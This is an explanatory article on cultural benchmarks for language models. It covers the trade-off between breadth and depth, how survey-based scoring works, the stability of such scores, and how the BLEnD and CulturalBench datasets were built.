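# Breadth versus depth in cultural benchmarks for language models

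## What a cultural benchmark is, and why breadth and depth compete

A cultural benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that tests what a language model knows about a culture or how well its answers fit that culture's values. Language models are the programs behind chatbots, and people in very different societies now use the same few of them. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) cites many studies in which models matched the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations better than those of other populations. Most cultural benchmarks are recent; 74 of the 105 datasets reviewed in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) date from 2024 or later.

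The everyday question of what gift to bring new parents has different answers in different countries. In China and Taiwan, a clock would be a poor choice because, as Wu and colleagues explain, the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the phrase for sending someone off to their death. The occasion may also be local. For example, one test query in *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025) is about a practical gift for a baby's hundred-day banquet in China.

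The answer also differs between regions of one country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people in five regions of India the same question for a benchmark called INDICA. Participants in the north agreed on jewelry, in the south on bangles, in the east and west on clothes, and in the center on jewelry and sweets. Even families who live near each other can differ. INDICA accepts an answer for a region if four of the five participants there agreed, so the fifth may well have named something else. Madhusudan and colleagues also warn that answers within a region may vary by religion, caste, gender, and whether people live in a city or a village.

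An *item* is a question or task in a benchmark, and its *gold answer* is the answer that counts as correct. For southern India, the gold answer to the gift item is "bangles". The *consensus threshold* is the share of respondents who must agree on an answer before it becomes the gold answer, here four of five. An *informant* is a member of a culture who supplies knowledge about it, rather than only checking statements that someone else wrote. An *annotator* is anyone who answers, labels or checks items that the benchmark's makers prepared. One person can be both, as INDICA's participants were when they wrote their own answers to ready-made questions.

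*Breadth* is how many cultures a benchmark covers. *Depth* is how many aspects of each culture it covers and how much of the variation within that culture it captures. A list of one typical baby gift for each of 60 countries would be broad but shallow.

Not every benchmark consists of factual questions like this one. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) sorted 20 benchmarks by the idea of culture behind them. Some treat culture as knowledge of foods, holidays and customs. Others treat it as preference, meaning shared moral or political attitudes, usually taken from surveys. Still others treat it as something people perform in a particular conversation or story, or look for stereotypes in a model's output. They judged that most of the prominent benchmarks rely on knowledge or preference. They picked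 the 20 by hand, so this judgment covers well-known examples rather than the whole field.

### Proxies: who belongs, and what to test

Datasets represent a culture through a *cultural proxy*, which is something easier to record that stands in for the culture, such as nationality, language or food. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) separates proxies for a culture's boundaries from proxies for its contents. Benchmark makers can use nationality, religion and ethnicity to decide who belongs to a culture, and food, etiquette and values to decide what to test. The gift item uses both kinds, since "South India" stands in for a group of people and the gift stands in for their customs around a birth.

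Most cultural datasets define their groups by region or language. Wu and colleagues count 80 of the 105 datasets that use region and 61 that use language (a dataset can use both), compared with 12 that use socioeconomic status, 8 that use religion and 7 that use ethnicity. In subject matter, 59 datasets cover social and political relations and 19 cover food and drink. The habit of equating cultures with countries persists in *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), which draws on people's own descriptions of what matters in their culture but still groups those people into nine countries, on the grounds that this is the norm in the literature.

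A proxy can leave out differences that make a gold answer wrong for many people. Liu and colleagues give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north. An item about "China" with a single gold answer would penalize a model for giving the other region's answer. *CulturalBench* (2024) has a national item of this kind, about which object makes a very bad gift for a Russian friend. The item may be sound if the taboo is general in Russia, but its form would not reveal an exception. Wu and colleagues classed 97.1% of their datasets as majority-focused, meaning that the scoring targets a group's dominant pattern and does not reward a model for knowing minority ones.

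Adding countries does not by itself solve this problem. *Whose Facts Count?*, a 2026 audit of benchmarks, points out that makers can add countries or translate questions while keeping the same rules about which knowledge is eligible. If those rules admit only facts found in reference works, for example, a benchmark may cover 100 countries and still leave out what people in any of them bring to new parents.

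### Four goals, two of which concern coverage

Zhou and colleagues find four goals in the research on culture and language models. An *adaptive* system suits its answers to the cultural setting, so its advice about a gift for someone's parents changes if the parents live in Taipei. A *discerning* system recognizes when adaptation is unwelcome and avoids stereotyping people. For instance, some dialect speakers may want software to understand their dialect but not to write in it. An *inclusive* system works well for many cultures. A *nuanced* system has detailed and extensive knowledge of each culture, including social categories that matter only locally.

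They group the first two goals, how to respond differently and when to, as *competence*. The inclusive and nuanced goals go together as *coverage*, since both concern how much cultural material a system includes, whether by adding cultures or by adding aspects of each culture. Coverage and competence are largely separate. A model could contain a great deal of information about gifts in every district of India and still present it at the wrong moment.

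Zhou and colleagues see a trade-off within each pair. For coverage, the trade-off comes from the choice of method. Researchers who want to cover many cultures usually define them by nationality and draw on surveys, because both are manageable at a large scale. Researchers who want detail turn to local informants, who can supply what a large survey misses but must be found and recruited separately in each place. A team that puts effort into one method has less left for the other.

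Their article sketches where most work falls on this trade-off but gives no measurements to support it. Other surveys give the trade-off some support. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) annotated more than 375 papers and found that dataset makers draw on established social-science frameworks less often than on other sources. They suggest that dataset makers may be giving up depth and precision for scale and convenience. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) sees a tension between breadth and grounding in recent large-scale efforts to collect cultural data, which can lose local detail.

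*The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) quantifies the contrast between breadth and depth by comparing tests of translation and reading in more than 100 languages with two dedicated cultural benchmarks that cover two cultures each. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the tests with over 100 languages are not cultural benchmarks and because it also serves to present GaoYao's own 34 cultures as an advance.

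The most direct evidence comes from what researchers admit about their own work. Zhou and colleagues read the limitations that the authors of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 had stated, and noted which proxies the papers used:

| Finding | Share of the 57 papers |
|---|---|
| Used nationality as a proxy | 36% |
| Named limited coverage of cultures as a weakness | 40% |
| Said the proxy was too coarse for variation within groups | 28% |
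| Named the static nature of the data as a weakness | 12% |

These weaknesses are self-reported, so each could be more common than the survey found, and Zhou and colleagues present the survey as illustrative, not exhaustive. Still, the two most frequently reported weaknesses have conflicting remedies, since benchmarks with limited coverage need more cultures, while correcting coarse boundaries requires studying fewer cultures more closely.

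Two collections of stereotypes in the sample divide this way. SeeGULL, which spans many countries, is listed as coarse, while SPICE, which was built with communities, is listed as having limited coverage. NormAd, a test of etiquette in 75 countries, carries both labels in the same list. Evidently, including 75 countries did not make its coverage sufficient and did not address the differences within each country.

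The criticism that benchmark data is static applies whether a benchmark covers one province or the whole world. Customs change, so a gold answer from 2023 can become outdated. Regular updates would mean paying for the answers again, which makes every other choice about size harder.

### The arithmetic of a fixed budget

The competition between breadth and depth follows from a simple identity:

**answers to collect = cultures × questions × informants per question**

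Here "questions" means the questions put to each culture, and "informants per question" means the people within that culture who answer each one. Suppose a team can afford 6,000 answers. It could spend them in any of these ways:

| Cultures | Questions for each culture | Informants per question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 1 | 6,000 |
| 12 | 100 | 5 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 240 | 5 | 6,000 |
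| 1 | 300 | 20 | 6,000 |

With 60 cultures and one informant each, the team cannot tell a custom from a personal habit. If the informant's family always gives books as gifts, books become the gold answer for the country. With five informants per culture, the team can set a consensus threshold, but it can cover only 12 cultures. If it drops all but one culture and recruits twenty informants there, it can begin to see how opinion divides, though still with a wide margin of error.

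Depth uses more of this budget because covering more aspects of a culture requires more questions, and covering variation within it requires separate groups of informants. Each group counts as a separate culture in the formula, so covering five regions of India requires as many answers as covering five countries.

INDICA shows how quickly this becomes a constraint. Madhusudan and colleagues put 611 questions to five people in each of five regions, for a total of 15,275 answers. India has 28 states and 8 union territories. With five people in each of those 36 units, the same number of answers would have covered only about 85 questions. Keeping all 611 questions would have left an average of fewer than one person per question in each unit. The team wanted a finer division and named recruitment and budget among its reasons for stopping at five regions.

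A team that wants to cover many languages can instead use fewer informants for each. *CulturALL* (2026) relied on 15 volunteers for 14 languages, with two for Chinese and one for each of the others. The Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese volunteers were Chinese nationals who had studied those languages. One Moroccan covered Arabic. A language's only volunteer may write excellent items, but there was no other volunteer from the same culture to disagree with them.

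The identity leaves out differences in what answers cost. A benchmark maker can get answers almost free from an international survey that has already been run in dozens of countries, which largely explains why broad benchmarks so often begin with surveys. The maker then has to accept the survey's questions and national categories. Answers from local informants usually have to be newly collected and paid for.

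### Thin and thick description

Answers also differ in how much they contain. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, made the term *thick description* central to anthropology, borrowing it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, two boys each contract an eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A thin description of the movement fits both boys, while a thick description includes the intention and the shared code that make one of the movements a wink. Some anthropologists objected that such interpretation lacks rigor, as Harrison recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Thick Description*, and their objection matters for anyone who wants to score the thickness of an answer.

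*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to tests of AI. Thin evaluation requires a fact or a rating without context, such as which gift is most common. Thick evaluation requires interpretation and reasons within a situation, such as what it would mean if a grandmother brought the bangles, or if she came without any. Thickness is therefore not the same as depth, since a benchmark of ten thousand multiple-choice questions about one country would be deep but thin.

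Thick answers take far more of each person's time. Qadri and colleagues worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, who proposed prompts for AI-generated images, individually commented on the results, and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers argue for using both thick and thin evaluation, since thin description can reveal broad patterns that close interpretation of a few cases would miss.

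Benchmarks that reuse national opinion surveys are toward the broad end, CulturalBench (45 countries) and BLEnD (16) are nearer the middle, and INDICA and the tests that members of a single culture write for themselves are toward the deep end. SeeGULL and SPICE both cover stereotypes, SeeGULL broadly and SPICE in depth. Global PIQA, SCALE and SEA-VL are attempts to reduce the trade-off, either by recruiting many local authors or by automating collection and using human work to fill the gaps.

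## National opinion surveys as tests of language models

Benchmarks that reuse existing survey answers often draw on the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. The World Values Survey is an international research project that has asked people about their beliefs and values in repeated waves. Pew is a nonpartisan American organization that polls people around the world on politics, religion, media and other subjects. These surveys are very large by the standards of cultural benchmarks. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) analyzed answers to the seventh wave of the World Values Survey from 87,882 people in 59 countries, or about 1,500 people per country, compared with five per region in INDICA.

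Questions in a benchmark made from an opinion survey usually have no correct answer. Whether a strong economy matters more than a good democracy, for example, is a matter of opinion, so the scoring rule measures how closely the distribution of a model's answers resembles that of a country's respondents.

### From questionnaire to score

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built an early benchmark of this type, GlobalOpinionQA, at the AI company Anthropic. Their procedure runs as follows:

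1. Take multiple-choice questions from existing surveys. GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556, of which 2,203 come from Pew and 353 from the World Values Survey. One asks whether employers should favor citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce.
2. For each country, divide the number of respondents who chose an option by the number who answered the question. This gives the country's distribution.
3. Put the same question and options to the model and record the probability it gives to each option.
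4. Compare the two distributions for each question, then average the results over all the questions.

The third step works because a language model computes a probability for every possible next word. A researcher with access to those probabilities can see how likely the model is to answer "A" or "B". Without that access, a researcher can ask the question many times and count the answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) recommends sampling each question dozens of times and using prompts that let the model reason before it answers.

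For the comparison, Durmus and colleagues used this formula:

**similarity of model and country = average over questions of (1 − Jensen-Shannon distance)**

The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far apart two distributions are. Call the country's distribution P and the model's Q, and let M be the distribution halfway between them. Then:

**divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)**

**distance = square root of the divergence**

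KL(P, M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all options of p × log(p/m), where p is an option's share in P and m is its share in M. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

Suppose a country splits 50/50 on a yes-or-no question and a model answers 90/10. The average of the two distributions is 70/30. The country's divergence from that average is 0.126 bits and the model's is 0.168 bits, which average to 0.147 bits. The square root is 0.383, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity of 0.62.

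Other measures would give different scores, and possibly different rankings. Libovický found only a weak correlation between two common measures, the mean squared distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Both also treat every question separately. People's answers to different questions are correlated, and a model can match a country's average on each question without reproducing those correlations. Libovický therefore proposes an additional measure, the self-correlation distance, which compares the correlations between answers in the model with those in people.

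Durmus and colleagues tested a single model, an Anthropic chatbot whose training text and human feedback were mostly in English. When they asked the questions as written, its answers were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions it was also far more certain than any population. It gave a 1.35% probability to preferring a strong economy over a good democracy, the choice of 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians. Such certainty lowers a model's similarity to every country with divided opinions, whichever side the model takes, so a low score can reflect overconfidence as well as a difference in values.

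In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. Its answers moved toward that country's, but sometimes reflected a stereotype. For example, about 31% of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, had called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that option a probability of 0.8% when the prompt named no country and 73.9% when it asked for a Russian's answer. In the Russian case, it gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, though 42% of Russians had chosen it.

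In the third experiment, which changed the language of the prompt, the model's answers in Russian were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. By contrast, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that changing the prompt's language can significantly improve the match with the corresponding country. The two studies used different models and methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

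The groups in these comparisons don't have to be countries. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used American opinion polls to compare models with 60 demographic groups inside the United States. Using countries as the unit is a choice, and it can have drawbacks.

### What a national distribution conceals

Suppose half of a country's people live in cities and half in villages. If 90% of city residents and 10% of villagers agree with a statement, and everyone else disagrees, the national distribution is 50/50.

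| Model's answers | Similarity to the country | Similarity to the cities | Similarity to the villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 90/10 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

A model that answers 50/50 matches the national figure perfectly, but its similarity to each half is only 0.62. A model that reproduces the cities' answers gets a much lower national score, but its average similarity to the two halves is slightly higher, at 0.64. Which model fits the country better depends on whether one cares about the population as a whole or the groups in it. Ranking models by the national score gives priority to the population as a whole, without any discussion of that choice.

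Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging within a country is a simplification, and that it is unclear what to do when people in a country disagree. They use whole distributions of answers, which preserve some of this disagreement, such as an even split between yes and no, but don't show who is on which side. A study that reduces each country to a mean rating loses even the split, since a neutral mean could come from moderates or from two opposed groups.

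### Everyday norms in 90 societies

A survey can also test a language model's knowledge if researchers ask the model to predict how people in a given society answered. In September 2026, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling did this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, using a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants had rated 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviors with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park, on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). A society's average for one scenario was typically based on 54 ratings.

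Four models then estimated the average rating for every scenario in every society, five times each. The researchers assessed the size of cultural differences by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the survey's standard deviation for the same scenario. A ratio of 1 means that the estimates vary as much across societies as the survey averages do. They assessed the pattern of differences by correlating the estimates with the survey averages across societies. A model that ranked all 90 societies correctly but halved every gap between them would get the pattern right and the size wrong.

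Each survey average comes from a limited number of people, so it contains chance error that makes societies look more different than they are. To correct for this, the researchers split each society's respondents into two halves and kept only the variation that both halves shared. They also corrected the correlations for noise in the survey and in the models' repeated answers.

| Model | Size of differences, relative to the survey | Same, after correction | Correlation with the survey | Same, after correction |
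|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 54% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 47% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 52% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 51% | 0.33 | 0.40 |

All four models understated the differences between societies, reproducing 47% to 54% of the surveyed variation after correction. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behavior. Accuracy varied widely between behaviors. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences when some of them find the behavior vulgar, which would leave more evidence in the models' training text. They treat this as provisional because they had only 15 behaviors to compare.

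Evidence from one country would have made the models look much more accurate. The researchers cite an earlier study in which language models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most human participants did. Both results can hold. Suppose three societies give a behavior average ratings of −1, 0 and +1, and a model estimates −0.5, 0 and +0.5. A test of only the middle society would find no error. A test of only the first would show that the model is half a point too lenient, but would not reveal the opposite error in the third.

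The shrinkage appears only when many societies are compared, so a benchmark of one society cannot reveal it, however many questions it contains. Three or four societies are also too few, because a standard deviation or correlation computed from so few points is mostly noise. The test needs a broad survey that asks the same questions in many places. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), an earlier comparison across countries, found signs of the same result. The models' profiles of all the countries lay close together, near the middle of the scale on almost all six cultural dimensions.

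Eriksson and colleagues found that, within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so avoiding the ends of the scale does not explain the shortfall in variation between societies. Prompts in local languages, which the team tried for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, depending on the model. The added variation was not always accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model recovered the surveyed difference between them in either English or Arabic. The cause of the shortfall is still unclear. The models may lack information about particular societies, or the prompts may fail to bring it out.

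The researchers also collected ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close their surveyed norms were to these ratings, the United States placed only between 4th and 24th. This refines the finding from GlobalOpinionQA. At least on everyday norms, the models' default ratings are close to their estimates for Americans, but less distinctively close to Americans' actual survey answers.

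The human samples were not nationally representative. On average, 70% of a society's participants were students, and the mean age was 28. However, three value measures from the same survey correlated with nationally representative data at between 0.73 and 0.85, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its accuracy. If students in different countries resemble each other more than the general populations do, the true differences between societies would be even larger than the survey found, and so would the models' shortfall.

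### How much variation lies inside countries

A single average for a society doesn't show how much the people who live there differ from one another. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies that had used the framework of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. They looked at four of its dimensions: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, "masculinity" (a preference for competition over care and quality of life), and discomfort with uncertainty. Depending on the dimension, differences between countries accounted for 16% to 21% of the total variation, and differences within countries accounted for the rest.

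The exact split is uncertain. The data points were averages for whole samples, since most of the studies had not published individual answers. Averaging hides the disagreement inside each sample, so the share of variation within countries would probably be even larger among individuals. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's original data in which country explained only 1% to 7% of the variation in answers to his survey questions. However, the 558 studies differed in year, questionnaire and type of respondent, and some of those differences will have counted as variation within a country, inflating that share.

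Taras and colleagues also grouped people in other ways. Occupation, with only seven categories, accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power, far more than country did. For masculinity, occupation accounted for 12.8% of the variation, compared with 18.5% for country. They report that many other groupings, including economic freedom, corruption and unemployment, separated people more cleanly than nationality did, relative to the number of groups. However, these are national statistics, so sorting samples by them mostly combines countries into larger groups and does little to reveal divisions within a country.

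More recent work uses individual answers and covers a wider range of subjects. Palikot and colleagues computed how much of the variation in each of 243 World Values Survey variables was between countries. The average was 31% for questions about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 9% for perceptions of science and technology. The variation between countries did not exceed the variation within them in any domain.

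These figures are directly relevant to GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on the same survey. A model's resemblance to the average Pakistani is more informative on questions about sex or prayer than on questions about technology, but a single score over 2,556 questions combines both kinds. Reporting scores by subject would be an easy improvement.

The split applies to values and attitudes, and we can't assume it holds for customs. Taras and colleagues say that country may be the best available grouping for language, customs and artifacts, although the regional disagreements in INDICA suggest caution there too.

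### Whether the scores are stable

The method assumes that a model has a definite set of answers to compare with a country's. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this assumption in *Randomness, Not Representation*, using five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the format. In one comparison, they reversed the order of the options, so that a list began with "not at all important" instead of "very important". In another, they asked the model to reply with either the option's number or its full text.

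To judge the size of the effects, they put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation between people's answers in 15 countries, which was 0.114. Formatting changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Reversing the order of the options could therefore change a model's answers more than the typical difference between countries.

Comparing the variation in a model's answers with the gaps between national averages is a demanding test. Most disagreement is within countries, so national averages lie close together, and even modest variation in a model's answers can exceed the gaps between them. But this is the right test for a claim that a model's values are closer to Canada's than to Japan's, because that claim depends on those gaps.

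Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences that models might reveal without being asked directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models to judge 600 pairs of letters as if they were hiring. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions, as did telling the model that it was a job applicant or a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Changing the number of points on the rating scale affected five of the six.

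Next, they tried to steer the models toward particular countries, as Durmus and colleagues had done. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. A prompt they had optimized on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. By this measure, the average opinion in one country was a better guide to another country than a model prompted to imitate it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models because it compares single answers with national averages, and a real individual would probably also be some distance from every national average.

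They also examined how much of a culture a test must cover. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then repeated the grouping with fewer dimensions and checked how well the results agreed. Agreement was close to chance with only one or two dimensions, and rose above 0.8 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) only when most of the dimensions were included. The human data showed the same pattern. A few questions about individualism are therefore weak evidence that a model fits a culture in general, which is an argument for depth in even the broadest survey.

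Khan and colleagues' last example shows how a single design choice can produce a striking result. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, using questions that forced a choice between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues found a similar hierarchy among 11 countries with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added one, the model chose it in every comparison. The model may still have had preferences, since developers train chatbots to avoid offensive statements and a neutral option makes that easy. Answers in either format therefore cannot be taken at face value.

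Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their designs in advance and deliberately look for conditions under which their own results fail, but they do not call survey-based evaluation fundamentally invalid. Some later evidence is more favorable to the method than theirs. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in language models, found that reversing the answer options moved average scores by only about 0.03. However, this figure is averaged over models, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

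*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also supports the objection. It measured how a model's agreement with various opinions changed as the researchers varied the mixture of opinionated text in its training. In most cases, reversing the order of the options reversed the direction of the change. A developer could thus conclude that training had pushed a model toward a view when the opposite order would have shown it moving away. Standard chatbots' answers in the same tests also depended on option order, so the special training was not the cause.

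*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) comes closest to showing which survey findings are robust. It placed models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, a two-dimensional chart of countries' values based on the World Values Survey. Changing the tone of the prompt moved a model by up to 2.4 units, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries. The models still clustered in the Western part of the map that emphasizes self-expression, but the position of any one model relative to particular countries was much less certain.

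The same article recommends that, before interpreting a score, researchers check how much it varies with repeated sampling, changes to the prompt, and the model's refusals to answer. Eriksson and colleagues did something like this in their study of norms. They asked about 30 of the scenarios in a different way and on a different scale, and all four models still underestimated the differences between societies under every version. Their main finding is better supported than most survey-based results, both because of this check and because it concerns a large pattern across 90 societies rather than one model's closeness to one country.

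Such checks need extra model runs but no new respondents, so even a team with little money can afford them. However, *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) points out that adding more prompts does not show whether a model has any consistent view behind its answers.

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters favored the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. A national distribution of answers thus partly reflects how people use rating scales, and changing the model's prompt cannot remove that distortion from the human data. A model could come closer to Japan's distribution simply by choosing the midpoint more often.

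## Everyday questions answered by people in many countries: BLEnD and CulturalBench

BLEnD and CulturalBench test models on everyday matters that opinion surveys seldom cover, such as what people eat in school cafeterias or what time they leave work. Both use new questions and answers from people in each place. BLEnD uses the same questions translated for every language (*parallel items*), while CulturalBench uses questions that people wrote separately for each country or region (*non-parallel items*). In both benchmarks, about five people per place answered or checked each question, so they differ mainly in who decided what to ask.

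BLEnD covers fewer places than CulturalBench but has far more questions about each. It has 500 questions for each of 16 places and five respondents per question, which comes to 40,000 responses. For CulturalBench, five people checked each of more than 3,000 questions, which comes to over 15,000 responses, and the final version has an average of 38 questions for each of 45 places.

### BLEnD: one set of questions for 16 places

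People rarely write down mundane facts, such as what they keep in their backyards, so models have little text from which to learn them. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, set out to test this kind of knowledge in 13 countries and three regions (West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria). They worked in four steps:

1. At least two people from each place supplied 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects: food, sports, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work. The instructions ruled out yes-or-no questions and stereotyped topics, such as who bears more responsibility for children at home.
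2. The team removed duplicates and any question that could apply to only one place. They turned the rest into 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and native speakers translated them.
3. Five people from each place answered each question in their own language, with up to three short answers apiece. They had to come from the place and to have spent more than half their lives there. If someone didn't know, the team looked for another respondent.
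4. One or two local reviewers removed answers that misread the question, merged variants such as "sleep" and "go to bed", and translated everything into English. The team then had a vote count for each answer.

BLEnD collected answers from five people per question, but the total number of respondents varied by place. For eight countries, it recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and spread the questions over many respondents, from 40 for Indonesia to 119 for the United Kingdom. Too few people could be found that way for the other eight places, so BLEnD recruited five directly for each, and those five answered every question. One person's unusual habits could therefore affect all 500 questions about Ethiopia, but only a small share of those about the United Kingdom. All five Ethiopian respondents were men, all five from Assam were women, and everyone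 from Azerbaijan and West Java was under 30.

Prolific had its own bias, as only one of the 59 Chinese respondents had spent their whole life in China, while 86% of the Greek respondents had always lived in Greece. North Korea was the hardest case. Three of its five respondents had spent less than half their lives there, and all five were over 40, so some of their answers may describe the country as it was years ago.

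BLEnD has two formats, one of which is short-answer. Its 15,000 short-answer items consist of 500 in English for each place and another 500 in the local language for every place except the United States and the United Kingdom. A model's answer counts as correct if it contains an answer that at least one respondent gave. The team left out questions that three or more respondents could not answer.

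The 37,557 multiple-choice items are all in English. The correct answer is the most popular one in the place the question is about, and the wrong options are popular answers from other places. The team dropped questions on which no two respondents in a place agreed, and used GPT-4 to remove wrong options that meant the same as a local answer. They made a separate item for each possible set of three wrong options, so a question with six usable wrong options produced 20 items.

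BLEnD turns some questions into many multiple-choice items, which inflates the totals. Iran has 3,699 items and Mexico has 1,899, but 2,135 of Iran's items are about holidays and come from at most 92 questions. Iran's larger total therefore does not mean that BLEnD tests Iranian culture in more detail than Mexican culture.

### A street-food question in eight places

One of the templates asks what street food people like to eat. These were the leading answers, with their votes:

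| Place | Leading answers |
|---|---|
| United States | hot dogs (4), hamburger (1), tacos (1) |
| United Kingdom | kebabs (2), burgers (2), fish and chips (2) |
| Mexico | tacos (5), quesadillas (3), tamales (2) |
| South Korea | stir-fried rice cakes (4), *bungeoppang*, a fish-shaped pastry (1) |
| North Korea | tofu rice (4), synthetic meat rice (2), *gimbap* (1) |
| Azerbaijan | doner kebab (5) |
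| Ethiopia | chips (4), *qollo*, a roasted grain snack (2) |
| Algeria | couscous (4), *chakhchoukha* (2), *rishta* (1) |

A model that answered "tacos" for the United States would get the short-answer item right because one respondent gave that answer, but the gold answer in the multiple-choice version would be "hot dogs". A single gold answer can mislead, as in the British result, where three foods tied for first place with two votes each.

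The two Koreas share a language, but their leading answers to this question have nothing in common. When asked about the holiday when families reunite, both gave the harvest festival Chuseok as the top answer, with Lunar New Year second or tied for first. Because the template is the same, we can see where two cultures differ and where they agree. Myung and colleagues compared every pair of places this way, and the most similar pairs were Indonesia and West Java, the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico.

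The comparison depends on the questions keeping the same meaning in translation, and some did not. The Arabic wording of the street-food question asks about *al-akalat al-shabiyya*, which can mean traditional dishes as easily as street food. That would explain why most Algerian respondents named couscous and two other dishes commonly cooked at home.

The drift is clearer in a question about popular weekend activities for a family with a child. American respondents suggested going to a park or bowling. The Hausa version asks which housework (*aikin gida*) children most like to do at the weekend, and three people in Northern Nigeria said sweeping. A model given the original English question has to guess "sweeping" or "washing" to score a point.

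The North Korean version of a question about the most important job perk went further and named three state benefits to choose from. These examples mean that a low score for a place can reflect a faulty translation as well as a gap in the model's knowledge, though they don't show how common the problem is across 500 questions and 13 languages.

### CulturalBench: separate questions for 45 places

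In CulturalBench, people in each place decided what to ask. A writer began with something from personal experience, such as the Singaporean habit of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turned this into a question with four options, which the writer could edit. A second AI program then tried to answer it, and the writer could revise the question until the program failed.

The platform suggested ways to make questions harder, including negation, synonyms, and wrong options that would be right in the United States. For example, a question about when Germans typically start drinking alcohol might include 21 as a tempting wrong answer.

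The team limited each writer to a maximum of three to seven questions, depending on how many writers were available for the place. They collected more than 3,600 questions and removed those with no real connection to a particular culture, leaving just over 3,000. They then recruited five annotators per place through Prolific to check the questions.

CulturalBench's checkers had to have the right nationality and to have lived mainly in the place before the age of 18. A 50-year-old who left Peru at 18 could therefore check questions about Peru, but if BLEnD had covered Peru, its rule would have excluded the same person from answering its questions about the country.

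The checkers could select several options, say that none was correct, or say that they didn't know. The team kept a question only if at least four of the five selected the same option. In the 2025 version of *CulturalBench*, this left 1,696 questions, 1,554 with one correct answer and 142 with several. The number per place ranges from 17 to 59 (China), and Canada has 19. With so few questions, a single one can move a country's score by several points, which is presumably why the published results are for groups of countries.

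Making questions harder with an AI opponent has side effects. In a pilot study, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 61% on writers' first versions to 50% by the tenth revision. If one country's writers kept revising for longer, its questions could end up harder, and models' lower scores could be mistaken for weaker knowledge of that country. Some of the added difficulty also has little to do with culture. One item asks which of four gestures is *not* a common way for Moroccans to show respect to their grandparents, and a model could get it wrong by missing the "not".

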